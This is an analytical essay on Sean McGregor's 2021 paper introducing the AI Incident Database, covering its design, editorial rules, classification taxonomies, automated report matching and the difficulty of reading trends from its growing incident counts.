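# Sean McGregor's 2021 paper on the AI Incident Database

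## What the paper argued and what it built

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public, searchable collection of harms and near harms involving deployed AI systems. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, opened it to the public in November 2020 and posted a six-page paper about it the same month. The Partnership on AI's *Workstream* listing dates his launch announcement to 18 November. The paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor 2021), formally appeared on 18 May 2021 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual AI research conference, under a track for applied work. It lists three affiliations for McGregor: the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions; Syntiant, where he worked on machine-learning hardware; and the Partnership on AI, which sponsored the database.

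The Partnership is a non-profit that brings technology companies together with universities, civil-society groups and media organisations to develop good practice for AI. Researchers from Apple, Amazon, DeepMind and Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft led its founding in late 2016, according to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and six directors from non-profits joined the board the following year. Companies and philanthropic foundations fund it. This backing is slightly awkward for a catalogue of AI failures, since the funders' own products were bound to appear in it, and the first numbered entry concerns Google's YouTube Kids. Under the rules on the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* page, non-profits hold half the board seats, the main corporate funding is not tied to specific projects, and directors do not decide the substance of the projects.

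In 2018, Partnership members were discussing an "AI failure taxonomy", a consistent way of sorting AI failures into kinds, but they had no collection of failures to sort. McGregor knew of aviation's databases, so he committed at a Partnership meeting to build one for AI, as he told The Next Web in *A closer look at the AI Incident Database of machine learning failures* (2021).

### The argument

Organisations were putting AI into transport, energy, health care, policing and recruitment. In *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI's post launching the database, McGregor wrote that even well-intentioned developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once their systems reach the real world. His examples were a trading algorithm that caused a market "flash crash" in 2010, an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a facial recognition system that led police to arrest an innocent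 person in 2019. Machine learning makes this problem worse than it is for ordinary software because, he told The Next Web, nobody can completely describe or exhaustively test a system that learns its behaviour from training data, and that behaviour can shift in unintended ways as the data change.

Older industries make up for poor foresight by remembering past failures, but AI systems were causing harm "without a collective memory of their failings", in the paper's words. McGregor argued that companies kept making the same mistakes in design, development and deployment because their teams had no agreed place to look up what had happened at other companies. He argued that a searchable record of past failures would let them stop repeating those mistakes.

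The launch post's central claim is fairly modest and hard to dispute: "Avoiding repeated AI failures requires making past failures known." The paper's title goes further and speaks of preventing repeats, which publication alone cannot do. Somebody has to consult the record before a product ships, notice that the product resembles an old failure, and have both the authority and the motive to change something. McGregor had a partial answer on motive. He told The Next Web that technology companies are famous for moving quickly without weighing bad outcomes, and that once someone lists and shares those outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". This argument is more about accountability than learning, and it depends on a court, regulator, customer or manager holding a company responsible for what it could have looked up.

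### The two models, and the lists that came before

McGregor took his design from two sources. The first, aviation, gave him the idea of a shared case file. Aviation safety specialists call an event an accident when it causes substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident when the risk of an accident rises substantially. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it is an accident if they are burned putting it out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, maintains the *Aviation Accident Database & Synopses*, where the public can search records of civil aviation accidents and selected incidents going back to 1962. The NTSB generally posts a preliminary report within days, and replaces it with a final description of the accident and its probable cause when the investigation ends.

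The idea of a shared number came from computer security. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list of publicly known software flaws, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. A person who finds a flaw asks MITRE or one of many authorised organisations for an identifier, which vendors, researchers and security staff then use to refer to the same flaw. An entry can be brief because others add to it. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* page, the US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score, a category of weakness and a list of affected products to each entry within its scope. A vendor can challenge an entry, which then carries a "disputed" tag.

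The CVE list held more than 141,000 entries when the AIID launched. New records have since risen from 1,184 in November 2020 to 17,223 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*. The AIID adopted the list's central feature by giving each incident one number. Editors gather the published accounts of an incident under its number, and outside organisations can attach their own labels.

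The comparison with CVE is limited because an AIID number identifies an event rather than a flaw in a particular piece of code. With a CVE number, a company can check automatically whether it runs the affected version, and the vendor knows what to patch. A person has to judge whether an AIID event is relevant to a different company's product.

Several people had kept lists of AI failures before McGregor, including Catherine Olsson (formerly of Google Brain and by then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy), Patrick Hall of the firm BNH.ai, and Charlie Pownall. They gave their lists to the project as starting material. McGregor's complaint was that the lists were informal, and that the field still had no widely used central place to record failures and no formal process for practitioners to find them. His database collected the incidents in one place, gave each a stable number, let users search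 the full text of the coverage, and accepted new submissions.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

The paper draws much of its persuasive force from aviation's safety record. It argued that air travel is among the safest forms of travel "in part" because the industry continually examines itself through shared records, and that improvements to safety systems and training have cut fatalities per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* page still makes this argument.

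The number comes from a personal blog. Javier (2020), in *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)*, divided airliner deaths by distance flown and found a fall from 3,218 deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres to a five-year average of 40. The arithmetic is sound, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the measure used. Flights have grown longer and aircraft carry more people, which makes the improvement per kilometre look larger. On the same blog, fatal accidents per million flights fell only 12-fold. Arnold Barnett of MIT, who prefers to count deaths per passenger boarding, found flying about 39 times safer in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977, as MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

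Flying became far safer by any of these measures, but none of these figures can establish how much the shared records contributed. Javier made no claim about causes. Barnett suggested a mix of technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of the US aviation regulator and the NTSB. The paper was therefore right to say "in part". The launch post left out that qualification and credited the whole eightyfold fall to "incident-motivated improvements", which is more than the evidence supports.

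A larger difficulty is that the two kinds of file contain different things. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section allows NTSB investigators to enter an accident site, inspect any related record, and test the aircraft and its engines. Since a 2024 amendment, they may also require operators and manufacturers to hand over recorders and design data. The NTSB usually aims to finish a case in 12 to 24 months, according to its *The Investigative Process* page. Manufacturers and airlines provide experts for the fact-finding but take no part in the analysis, and the NTSB bars anyone in a legal or litigation role from the investigation, according to its *The Party System* page. The NTSB issues safety recommendations at the end, and when one is addressed to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires a written reply within 90 days.

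The AIID's staff cannot demand logs, training data or source code. No law obliged AI companies to report failures when McGregor built the database, so he relied on events that the popular or research press had covered. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* page tells readers to treat the contents as "public incidents", a subset of the incidents the industry knows about.

Aviation also keeps records that no investigator has checked. Turri and Dzombak (2022), who compared AI incident databases with older ones, describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which holds over a million confidential reports. But those reports come from pilots, mechanics and flight attendants who were there, while a journalist writing about a failed AI system usually sees only the outcome and the company's statement. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) later stressed that people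 in aviation report failures because they trust the system to prevent a recurrence instead of punishing them, and that AI does not yet have this culture.

So the analogy better supports using the database to learn what types of harm are possible than using it to find their causes. Press accounts are often good enough to show that a type of harm can happen, which helps people who hadn't imagined it. They are much weaker on why it happened, which an engineer needs to know to remove the cause.

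### Who was supposed to use it

McGregor wrote a scenario for each of four kinds of user. In one, a product manager specifying a recommender system for children finds incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended disturbing videos to young viewers. She then writes requirements for the technology, marketing and content moderation before anyone builds the product. In another, a social network is about to launch automatic translation. Its corporate risk officer searches the database for "translate", gets 40 reports, and reads about a man who was arrested after a greeting was mistranslated. McGregor wrote that no technique of the time could rule out such an error, but that the network could at least label the text clearly as a machine translation.

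In one of McGregor's four examples, an engineer working on a self-driving car learns from incident 36, which happened in the Chinese city of Ningbo. Cameras at a crossing there picked out jaywalkers and put their faces on a public screen. The screen showed Dong Mingzhu, a well-known businesswoman, when she was nowhere near the crossing. Shen reported in *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"* that the camera had caught her face in an advertisement on the side of a passing bus. The traffic police admitted the mistake, deleted the record and said they had upgraded the system. The engineer concludes that safety tests must include pictures of people as well as real people. I think most readers would find this the best of the four examples, because the lesson applies to a quite different product and because the press account happens to include the cause.

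The fourth group was researchers, who already studied single cases but could not track incidents across a whole population, for instance to see whether policing failures were becoming more common. At launch, a search for "policing" returned 14 distinct incidents. Each had a number that scholars could cite, and their papers could be added to the database as further reports. But the database is an unreliable measure of how often failures occur because it depends on press attention, and a rise in entries may only mean that more journalists were looking.

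The children's recommender also casts doubt on the diagnosis. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1* page lists 14 reports, beginning with a 2015 petition against inappropriate content in the app. In 2017 YouTube published a post on how it was toughening its approach. In 2018 the press reported that the app still showed disturbing videos, and the company apologised again. The failure recurred for three years even though the company knew about it, so ignorance of the past doesn't explain why it continued. A shared record might still have helped a product manager at another firm, as in McGregor's story.

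### The software

The AIID stores each record as a self-contained file in a document database, which allows flexible fields instead of requiring every record to have the same ones. This suits a subject whose categories were not yet settled, because new kinds of labels can be added without rebuilding what is already there. Small applications built around the database run mostly in the visitor's browser. The project is open source, and in a letter to the US standards agency NIST, the Partnership on AI (2021) explained that the aim was to let many communities build their own views of the same data.

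The two most important applications are Discover and Submit. Discover searches the full text of the stored reports as the user types, and lets the user narrow the results by source, author, submitter or incident number. At launch, a search for "facial recognition" returned 89 reports. Because the search covers the full text, product managers and engineers can use the terms of their own field without first learning a classification system. Submit is a form where anyone can propose a published report for inclusion, and an editor decides what to do with it.

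The software builds most of the rest of the site in advance. It queries the database once, when it assembles the site, and saves the finished pages as files. Opening one of these pages therefore requires no database request, whereas many websites query their database on every visit. This was a sensible design for a small team running a free public service, because a burst of readers after a news story adds little to the load.

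The paper describes this system and the reasoning behind it. It doesn't test whether the database prevents failures, either by comparing teams that consulted it with teams that did not or by counting repeated failures before and after. At launch, McGregor could show only that organizations were interested. Large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and research institutes had asked to collaborate. Two months later he told The Next Web that people in AI had begun sharing incident records to motivate changes to their products, but he named no product that had changed. He added that "we are just starting to realize the benefits of the system".

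## How reports become incidents

A record starts when someone uses the Submit form to send a link to a published document about an event. The submitter fills in the document's title, authors, publication date and full text, and can propose a date for the event. If the event is already in the database, the submitter can also give its incident number. In 2020 every report entered the database with seven facts: title, source, author, submitter, publication date, incident date and incident number. McGregor called these "objective facts", which is fair for all but the last two, because an editor often has to judge when an incident happened and whether two reports concern the same one.

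Today's editors work from a long manual by Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, and McGregor. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell them to check four things before creating a number:

- The report describes a specific event, so that an editor can say what happened, to whom and in what setting.
- The harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.
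- Somebody or something suffered real harm, or came close to it.
- The event is not already in the database.

If the event is already in the database, the editor attaches the report to the existing incident number. The editor records a warning about something that might happen as an "issue" and leaves out stories in which AI is only part of the background. For example, a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme doesn't qualify if it was caused by a failure of ordinary access controls and not by an AI component.

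If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as an incident of near harm, because only outside help prevented an injury. The event usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because its safeguard worked.

The editor then writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, determines the date, and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. Editors do not investigate whether the allegations are true. An incident number therefore means that somebody publicly alleged a harm and an editor found it within scope.

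### Why 18 reports share one number

At launch, incident 3 consisted of 18 reports on the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners. An automated flight-control system called MCAS had acted on faulty sensor data and repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. McGregor gave three reasons for keeping so many reports of one incident. People disagreed about how far the technology or human factors were to blame, and several reports could show the range of views. The number of reports gave a rough idea of public interest. And because different writers use different words, more reports made the incident easier to find. For example, one headline on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* page concerns "sensor data error" and another "autopilot and pilot skills", so a search for either subject leads to the same record.

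The number of reports has turned out to be a poor measure of interest in an incident. McGregor expected incident 3 to collect thousands of reports once the public could submit them, but the AI Incident Database lists only about 20 for it. People have evidently not submitted most of the coverage. The current guide also discourages duplicates. Editors should add a report only when it provides material facts, a primary document, a formal response or a substantially different perspective.

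Incidents at first had numbers but no titles. McGregor left them untitled because accounts of an event change as people learn more and because the Partnership's corporate and non-profit members would have struggled to agree on the wording. Editors now write titles and add "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" where the facts are in dispute. They state a violation directly once a court or regulator has formally found one, but keep "alleged" if a company settles without admitting anything.

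### The first collection

Around the database's launch in November 2020, McGregor told the AI newsletter The Batch that it held 1,174 articles covering 77 incidents (*Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*). A chart the project published two years later also shows somewhat fewer than 100 incidents in the database that month. The paper's "more than 1,000" therefore refers to articles, about 15 per incident on average.

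In the paper, McGregor thanks Roman Yampolskiy and Sam Yoon, as well as Olsson, Hall and Pownall, for collecting incidents. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and the AI Incident Database's *About* page describes Yoon as a contractor to the Partnership.

The AI Incident Database collected reports under a broad idea of AI. The Batch reported that this included deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed rules, as well as machine learning, with MCAS as the example. An annotator later noted on incident 3's page that it was unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or just sophisticated rules. The database's editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules rather than a fixed definition of AI, on the grounds that computer scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about what AI is. This breadth suits a product team, which can learn from MCAS's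 dependence on a single sensor however the software was designed, but it is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know how often machine learning fails.

McGregor (2021) acknowledged in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database was in English only and that its submitters came largely from the English-speaking world. People at Partnership organisations had reported much of the original data, which he called a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft were among the companies with the most incidents. Even so, more than half of the incidents involved systems from much smaller organisations.

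The project has since added machine translation, which mainly helps people read the records and does little to change which events are included. In 2026, Atherton and McGregor still warned that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting were likely to be overrepresented. They added that a lack of records for a country or sector is not evidence that incidents haven't happened there.

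### Incidents, issues and variants

The original criteria covered only harms and near harms that had happened, so reports about risks piled up in the review queue. By late 2022 the editors had handled more than 2,000 reports, and McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category for reports about risks in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues gave examples from the queue, including a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could press charges but had not yet caused harm, and a report that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems, a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

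The paper defines three terms:

- An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".
- An issue is a harm that someone attributes to an AI system but that has not happened yet, or that nobody has found.
- A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database.

The distinction between issues and incidents resembles that between a known weakness in computer security and an event in which the weakness exposes something. McGregor and colleagues also had future laws in mind. If a country punished companies for failing to disclose incidents, a company could report a doubtful case as an issue, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and leave the classification until later.

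A chatbot or image generator can produce thousands of similar harmful outputs, too many for editors to research separately. Editors can collect these outputs as variants under the first incident of the kind. A variant needs no outside press coverage. McGregor and colleagues hoped that large sets of variants, with the inputs that produced them, would become material for safety tests.

The format NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT# extends the incident number so that people can cite a single variant. The namespace identifies the body that issued the number. In 2022 the only namespace was "AIID", but later ones could be country codes. A number without a variant part still refers to the original incident, so old citations keep working.

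The description on Incident 3's page, for example, now covers only the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed 189 people. The Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, which killed 157, appears below it as a variant, still marked "unreviewed". Investigators found that MCAS had responded to bad sensor data in both cases, so the second crash fits the definition of a variant well. In the new format, the first crash would be AIID:3 and the second could be AIID:3.1.

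### The checkpoint example

McGregor and colleagues tested the scheme on a much harder case. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. None described a known misidentification of a Palestinian.

Under the old rules, an editor had to accept these reports as an incident or leave them out, and either choice could be disputed. One could argue that the system's existence alone harmed Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, which would make it an incident. But the soldiers at the checkpoint might impose the same harms without the software, in which case the reports would not meet the requirement that the harm depend on AI. Recording the reports as an issue kept them in the database without deciding whether they described an incident.

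If a misidentification became known, an editor would create an incident and move the accumulated reports to it. Each later misidentification by the same system would become a variant, because the system's purpose, the technical failing, the type of harm and the harmed population would all be the same. Editors could then record these errors without investigating each one separately.

The scheme works well once errors occur, but classifying the first stage as an issue isn't entirely neutral. An issue is by definition a harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected, while people who object to the face scanning itself believe it does harm every day. The argument about the soldiers doesn't fully answer them, because removing the cameras would end the scanning even if other mistreatment continued. Atherton and McGregor now list privacy among the interests that an incident can harm,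 so an editor today might have a stronger case for calling the scanning an incident, provided a report described a specific event.

### What editors find hard

In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), Khoa Lam, then the senior editor, said the most important challenge was deciding whether something was an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and described four recurring problems.

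The first problem is unclear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. No outsider can say exactly when the authorities began using the algorithm, so the incident has no clear start. It has no clear end either, because many children went into foster care and the families' financial burdens were severe. An editor also has to choose between one record for the whole scandal and one for each family. The database has a single record, incident 101.

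Atherton and McGregor now give editors an order of preference for dates. Editors should use the date of the event if they can find it, then the date of the first harm, then that of the earliest event in a series. If none of these is available, they can use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report, and the publication date only as a last resort. The recorded date can be wrong even when the event is well documented. Incident 3's page gives 27 October 2018 as the incident date, but the Lion Air plane crashed on 29 October, the date given in the annotations on the same page.

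The second problem is repeated events. Several Tesla crashes may involve the same software, but reports often lack the technical detail to show whether the crashes had the same cause, and official investigations may group them together. The problem is worse with language models, because when a model has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer could affect thousands of people. The database's proposed solution was variants, but an editor can use them only when the reports identify the system and the cause. When the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the incidents as related instead.

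Some harms affect society at large and may not be visible in any one person's life. Incident 348, for example, is titled "YouTube Recommendation Reportedly Pushed Election Fraud Content to Skeptics Disproportionately". It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate could be serious. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database included such cases even though they were difficult to compare with others. Under the stricter 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events should be an issue. This makes the incident records easier to compare, but some of the broadest harms will now appear only among the issues.

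The last problem is missing facts. Editors rely on public documents, which often omit how a system worked or how many people it affected. Companies know more, but their logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Even with full records, an editor has to judge what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues concluded that mandatory reporting would reduce these gaps but not eliminate them.

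### Who submits the reports

McGregor hoped the database would grow from the work of a small team into "community owned infrastructure". To encourage volunteers, he built a public leaderboard of submitters, because he thought people would give more time to a shared resource if others could see their contributions. Recruitment worked for a while. In 2023, half of the active editors had earned their positions by submitting many good incidents, and by 2024 the database had 96 named submitters.

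The July 2026 leaderboard on the AI Incident Database's site is far more lopsided:

| Contributor | New incidents | Reports added to existing incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 902 | 1,011 |
| Anonymous | 156 | 244 |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 230 |

Atherton, who joined as a volunteer in June 2022, had contributed more than three times as many new incidents as the next two entries combined. The "Anonymous" entry may cover many people. The site listed only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, and described Lam as a former incident editor.

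Having one main contributor probably makes the records more consistent, but it also makes the database's coverage depend heavily on what that person reads and has time to enter. A large group of submitters would have biases too, but they would be more likely to catch what others missed. When the same person finds, submits and edits an incident, there is also less chance that a second reader will question the decision.

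### Matching reports by machine

Software can take over part of this work. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues tested whether a program could find the right incident for a new report. They removed the issues from an October 2024 copy of the database, which left 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Their program used a language model to turn the title and text of each report and incident into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. It then ranked the incidents by their similarity to the report. They trained the models on three-quarters of the data and held back 475 reports for the final test.

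The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword method. With titles alone, the best model scored 77.2%, so most of its improvement over the keyword method depended on having the full text. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.3% as training data was added, although it dipped to 88.3% along the way.

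These results are strong, but the task was narrower than the one editors face. Every report in the test had a correct match in the database, whereas an editor must first decide whether the event is an incident and whether it is new. Russo and colleagues left testing in the editors' workflow for future work.

They also described matching as a manual job, which was not quite right, because editors were already using a similar tool to spot duplicates. Three students at Oregon State University had built it (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022, *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*). The tool matched reports to their own incidents about 94% of the time, but did less well on short texts. The newer method is therefore better seen as a possible upgrade to this tool, which suggests matches for an editor to confirm.

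The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has automated nearly the whole process. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies groups of articles about the same event, drawn from more than 150,000 articles a day. OpenAI models then discard irrelevant events, classify and summarise the rest, and check whether each new event belongs with an earlier one.

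The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, more than two editors could have produced by hand. But the total includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, and the models apply that term broadly. One entry from 2 December 2026 is a warning by Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction, a kind of forecast that the AIID's editors normally exclude from their incidents. The AIID also counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD reserves that word for actual harm. Paeth and colleagues planned in 2024 to bring the AIID's "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the AIID's guide still used "issues" in October 2026.

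Human editing can keep one event from being recorded twice, as the 737 MAX crashes show. The OECD has at least two records of them. *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) grew out of news that February that US prosecutors were examining whether Boeing's chief pilot had misled regulators. *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) came from coverage that June of plans to test the redesigned system. Both records describe the same two crashes and faulty system. An AIID editor would have filed both stories under incident 3, because a later investigation or repair does not create a new event.

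These two records predate the method the OECD adopted in November 2024, and the OECD has been reprocessing its older entries. But the current method has a similar weakness, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Lawsuits and official findings usually come months or years later, so anyone using the monitor to count harmful events would first have to merge the duplicates.

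## How incidents are classified and what the counts show

The AI Incident Database has never had an official classification of its incidents. Each report at launch included facts such as its source and date, but not the kind of harm or its cause. McGregor left classification to outside organisations, each of which could write its own taxonomy, a set of labels that it defines and applies to incidents.

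His reason was that members of the Partnership on AI held opposing views on basic questions. In 2018 Google announced the Inclusive Images competition, which was meant to reduce bias in software that classifies pictures. A Partnership working group briefly considered endorsing it, but members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. Someone who objects to cameras classifying people would not consider it an improvement for the software to work equally well on everyone. Members who could not settle that question were unlikely to agree on one set of labels for facial recognition failures.

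McGregor's solution was to start each label with a namespace, a prefix showing who owns the label. His mock-up of the search page had labels such as "Fairness:RacialBias" and "Industry:Policing". A fairness charity might define the first and a business consultancy the second, without needing each other's approval. A user could then filter by both to find policing incidents that involved racial bias. He expected rival taxonomies to compete for users' attention.

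The paper contained only this mock-up. The first complete taxonomy came in July 2021, when McGregor announced that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had classified every incident in the database.

### What counts as harm

CSET's first taxonomy covered the type and severity of harm, the groups affected, the sector and the broad function of the AI system. Georgetown students assigned the labels, many of which required judgement, and two careful readers could easily put the same event in different categories. For example, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines "negligible" harm as a minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy, while "minor" harm includes limited damage to property or social stability.

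CSET's later AI Harm Taxonomy, from 2023, tried to make such judgements more consistent. It divides harm into two kinds:

- Tangible harm is an injury, loss or damage that someone can observe.
- Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly, and often depends on social norms or cultural context.

Annotators also record whether the harm happened, nearly happened or might happen later. CSET repeatedly revised the definitions and examples and added questions to direct annotators to the essential details. Paeth and colleagues reported that this reduced disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm was especially difficult to classify because reports often don't make clear whether it definitely occurred or was only possible.

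Better definitions can't fully solve this problem. In the checkpoint case, people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the scanning itself is a harm. A similar disagreement caused the Google endorsement to fail.

### Inferring the cause of incident 72

CSET's taxonomies mostly describe what happened to people. Press reports rarely explain what went wrong inside the system, so Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that experts infer it. Their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy links three sets of labels, which describe what the system was for, how its developers built it, and which technical faults led to the harm.

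They used incident 72 as their worked example. A man posted "good morning" on a social network, the network's software translated it as "attack them", and police arrested him. An annotator would proceed as follows:

1. The annotator reads the reports and assigns the goal "Translation", which the text states plainly.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The database has several, including incident 59, on gender bias in Google Translate.
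3. People who know the technology explain how developers usually build translation systems and what their known weaknesses are.
4. The annotator uses all of this to choose likely methods, such as a particular type of neural network.
5. The annotator then gives more attention to earlier incidents that share those methods.
6. Finally, the annotator chooses likely technical causes. One candidate for a mistranslation would be "distributional bias", a fault in how well the training data represent the language people actually use.

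The annotator links each label to a passage in the reports, explains the choice in a comment, and marks the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only more likely than not. Another expert can then see the reasoning and upgrade or reject the label.

In the 2022 pilot, researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, for a total of about 300 labels. Of these, 51.32% were "potential". Pittaras and McGregor say that goals are nearly always known, so methods and causes are more uncertain than this figure suggests. If all the goal labels were "known", about six in ten of the method and cause labels were "potential".

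Marking the guesses is the scheme's best feature, but in step 2 an expert's guess about one translation failure becomes evidence for the next. An early mistake could therefore spread through a group of similar incidents, so even a hundred incidents with the same "potential" cause would not be independent findings.

The focus on technical faults also leaves out other causes, such as how people act on a system's output. Incident 72 happened because software mistranslated a post and police acted on the translation. Police could presumably have avoided the arrest by asking someone who could read the original post, whatever the fault in the software. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add the views of specialists in fields such as ethics and governance.

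Other incidents involve no technical fault. For example, a fraudster's voice-cloning software may work exactly as its developer intended. Paeth and colleagues accept that the GMF taxonomy need not cover such cases, but these cases now make up much of the database. Scams and impersonation were the largest group among the incidents added from May to July 2026, with 27 of 148.

### How much of the database has labels

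By 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents. The CSET harm taxonomy covered 214 of them (at most 29%), and the GMF taxonomy covered 188 (at most 25%). The database's *List of taxonomies* still includes both.

McGregor avoided a dispute over labels by letting anyone write them, but coverage is low because nobody has to keep applying them to new incidents. CSET presented its harm taxonomy more as an illustration of what annotators could do than as a complete index. A user who filters by "tangible harm" therefore sees only matches among the labelled incidents, and may wrongly conclude that the others did not involve it. Full-text search avoids this problem, so it is the safer starting point for a product team.

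### Can language models apply the labels?

Language models could close the gap cheaply. MIT's AI Incident Tracker already uses one to classify the AIID's incidents under five schemes, and *Time* magazine and the *2026 World Disasters Report* have used its results. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of how well such models perform.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and classified each incident separately, using the same instructions as eight models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers, which MIT compared with the models' answers.

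MIT used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement on ratings that run from low to high. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The penalty for disagreement grows with the square of the distance between two ratings, so a three-step difference counts nine times as heavily as a one-step difference.

The two reviewers' agreement score was 0.31 on the severity of harm, which is "fair" on the usual scale. It was 0.56, or "moderate", on the EU AI Act's risk level, which ranges from minimal to unacceptable. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on severity, the broad type of risk and the cause (the stage at which the harm arose and whether it was intentional). But four of the eight models scored below zero on the EU risk level.

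MIT then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' errors and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 reached or exceeded the human level on all five schemes. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

These results are encouraging, but they don't yet show that the models classify as well as experts. With 10 incidents, one changed answer moves most of the scores by 10 percentage points. MIT also tested the new instructions on the same incidents it had used to write them. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

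The human baseline was probably also too low. MIT compared the reviewers' first answers with each other, but compared the models' answers with those the reviewers reached after discussion. The final answers should contain fewer slips, so a model could agree with them more often than the reviewers first agreed with each other, without being a better judge than either reviewer.

The low human score on severity matters even if the models improve, because a chart showing that incidents are becoming more severe depends on ratings that two experts reading the same reports often disagreed on. Using one model throughout would make the ratings more consistent without making them correct.

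### Why a rising count is hard to read

The simplest trend, which doesn't depend on how incidents are classified, is the database's rapid growth. Incident numbers rose from 1253 at the end of October 2025 to at least 1828 in mid-November 2026, when incident 1828 appeared on the AI Incident Database home page. The editors added about 36 incidents a month from November 2025 to January 2026, and about 60 a month from August to mid-November 2026.

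These figures show when editors created the records, which can be years after the events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed the 108 incidents added from November to January with the date of each event. They included one from 2020, four from 2023 and seven from 2024. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (2026) give the same details for the next two batches. Sorting all three by event date produces a different picture from the running total:

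| Added to the database | Incident numbers | New incidents | Event in the same three months | Earlier event | No date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 62 | 45 | 1 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 45 | 64 | 0 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 56 | 88 | 4 |

The number of new incidents rose by 37% between the first batch and the third, but the number of events from the same three months fell from 62 to 56. All of the growth came from older events and a few without dates.

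Much of this reflects what Atherton chose to research. In the spring he searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and found fake medical advertisements from 2024 that the database had missed. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election then led him to search back through the local press. About 15 of the 148 incidents worldwide in the third batch concern Kosovo. Because these searches made the database more complete, its growth is a poor guide to what was happening in the world. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

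Counting by event date removes this distortion but introduces another, because counts for recent periods are always incomplete. The first batch contained 62 events from November to January. The next two batches added 28 and 17 more from those months, bringing the total to 107 by the end of July. Comparing the newest quarter with an older one would therefore tend to show a fall that later entries might erase.

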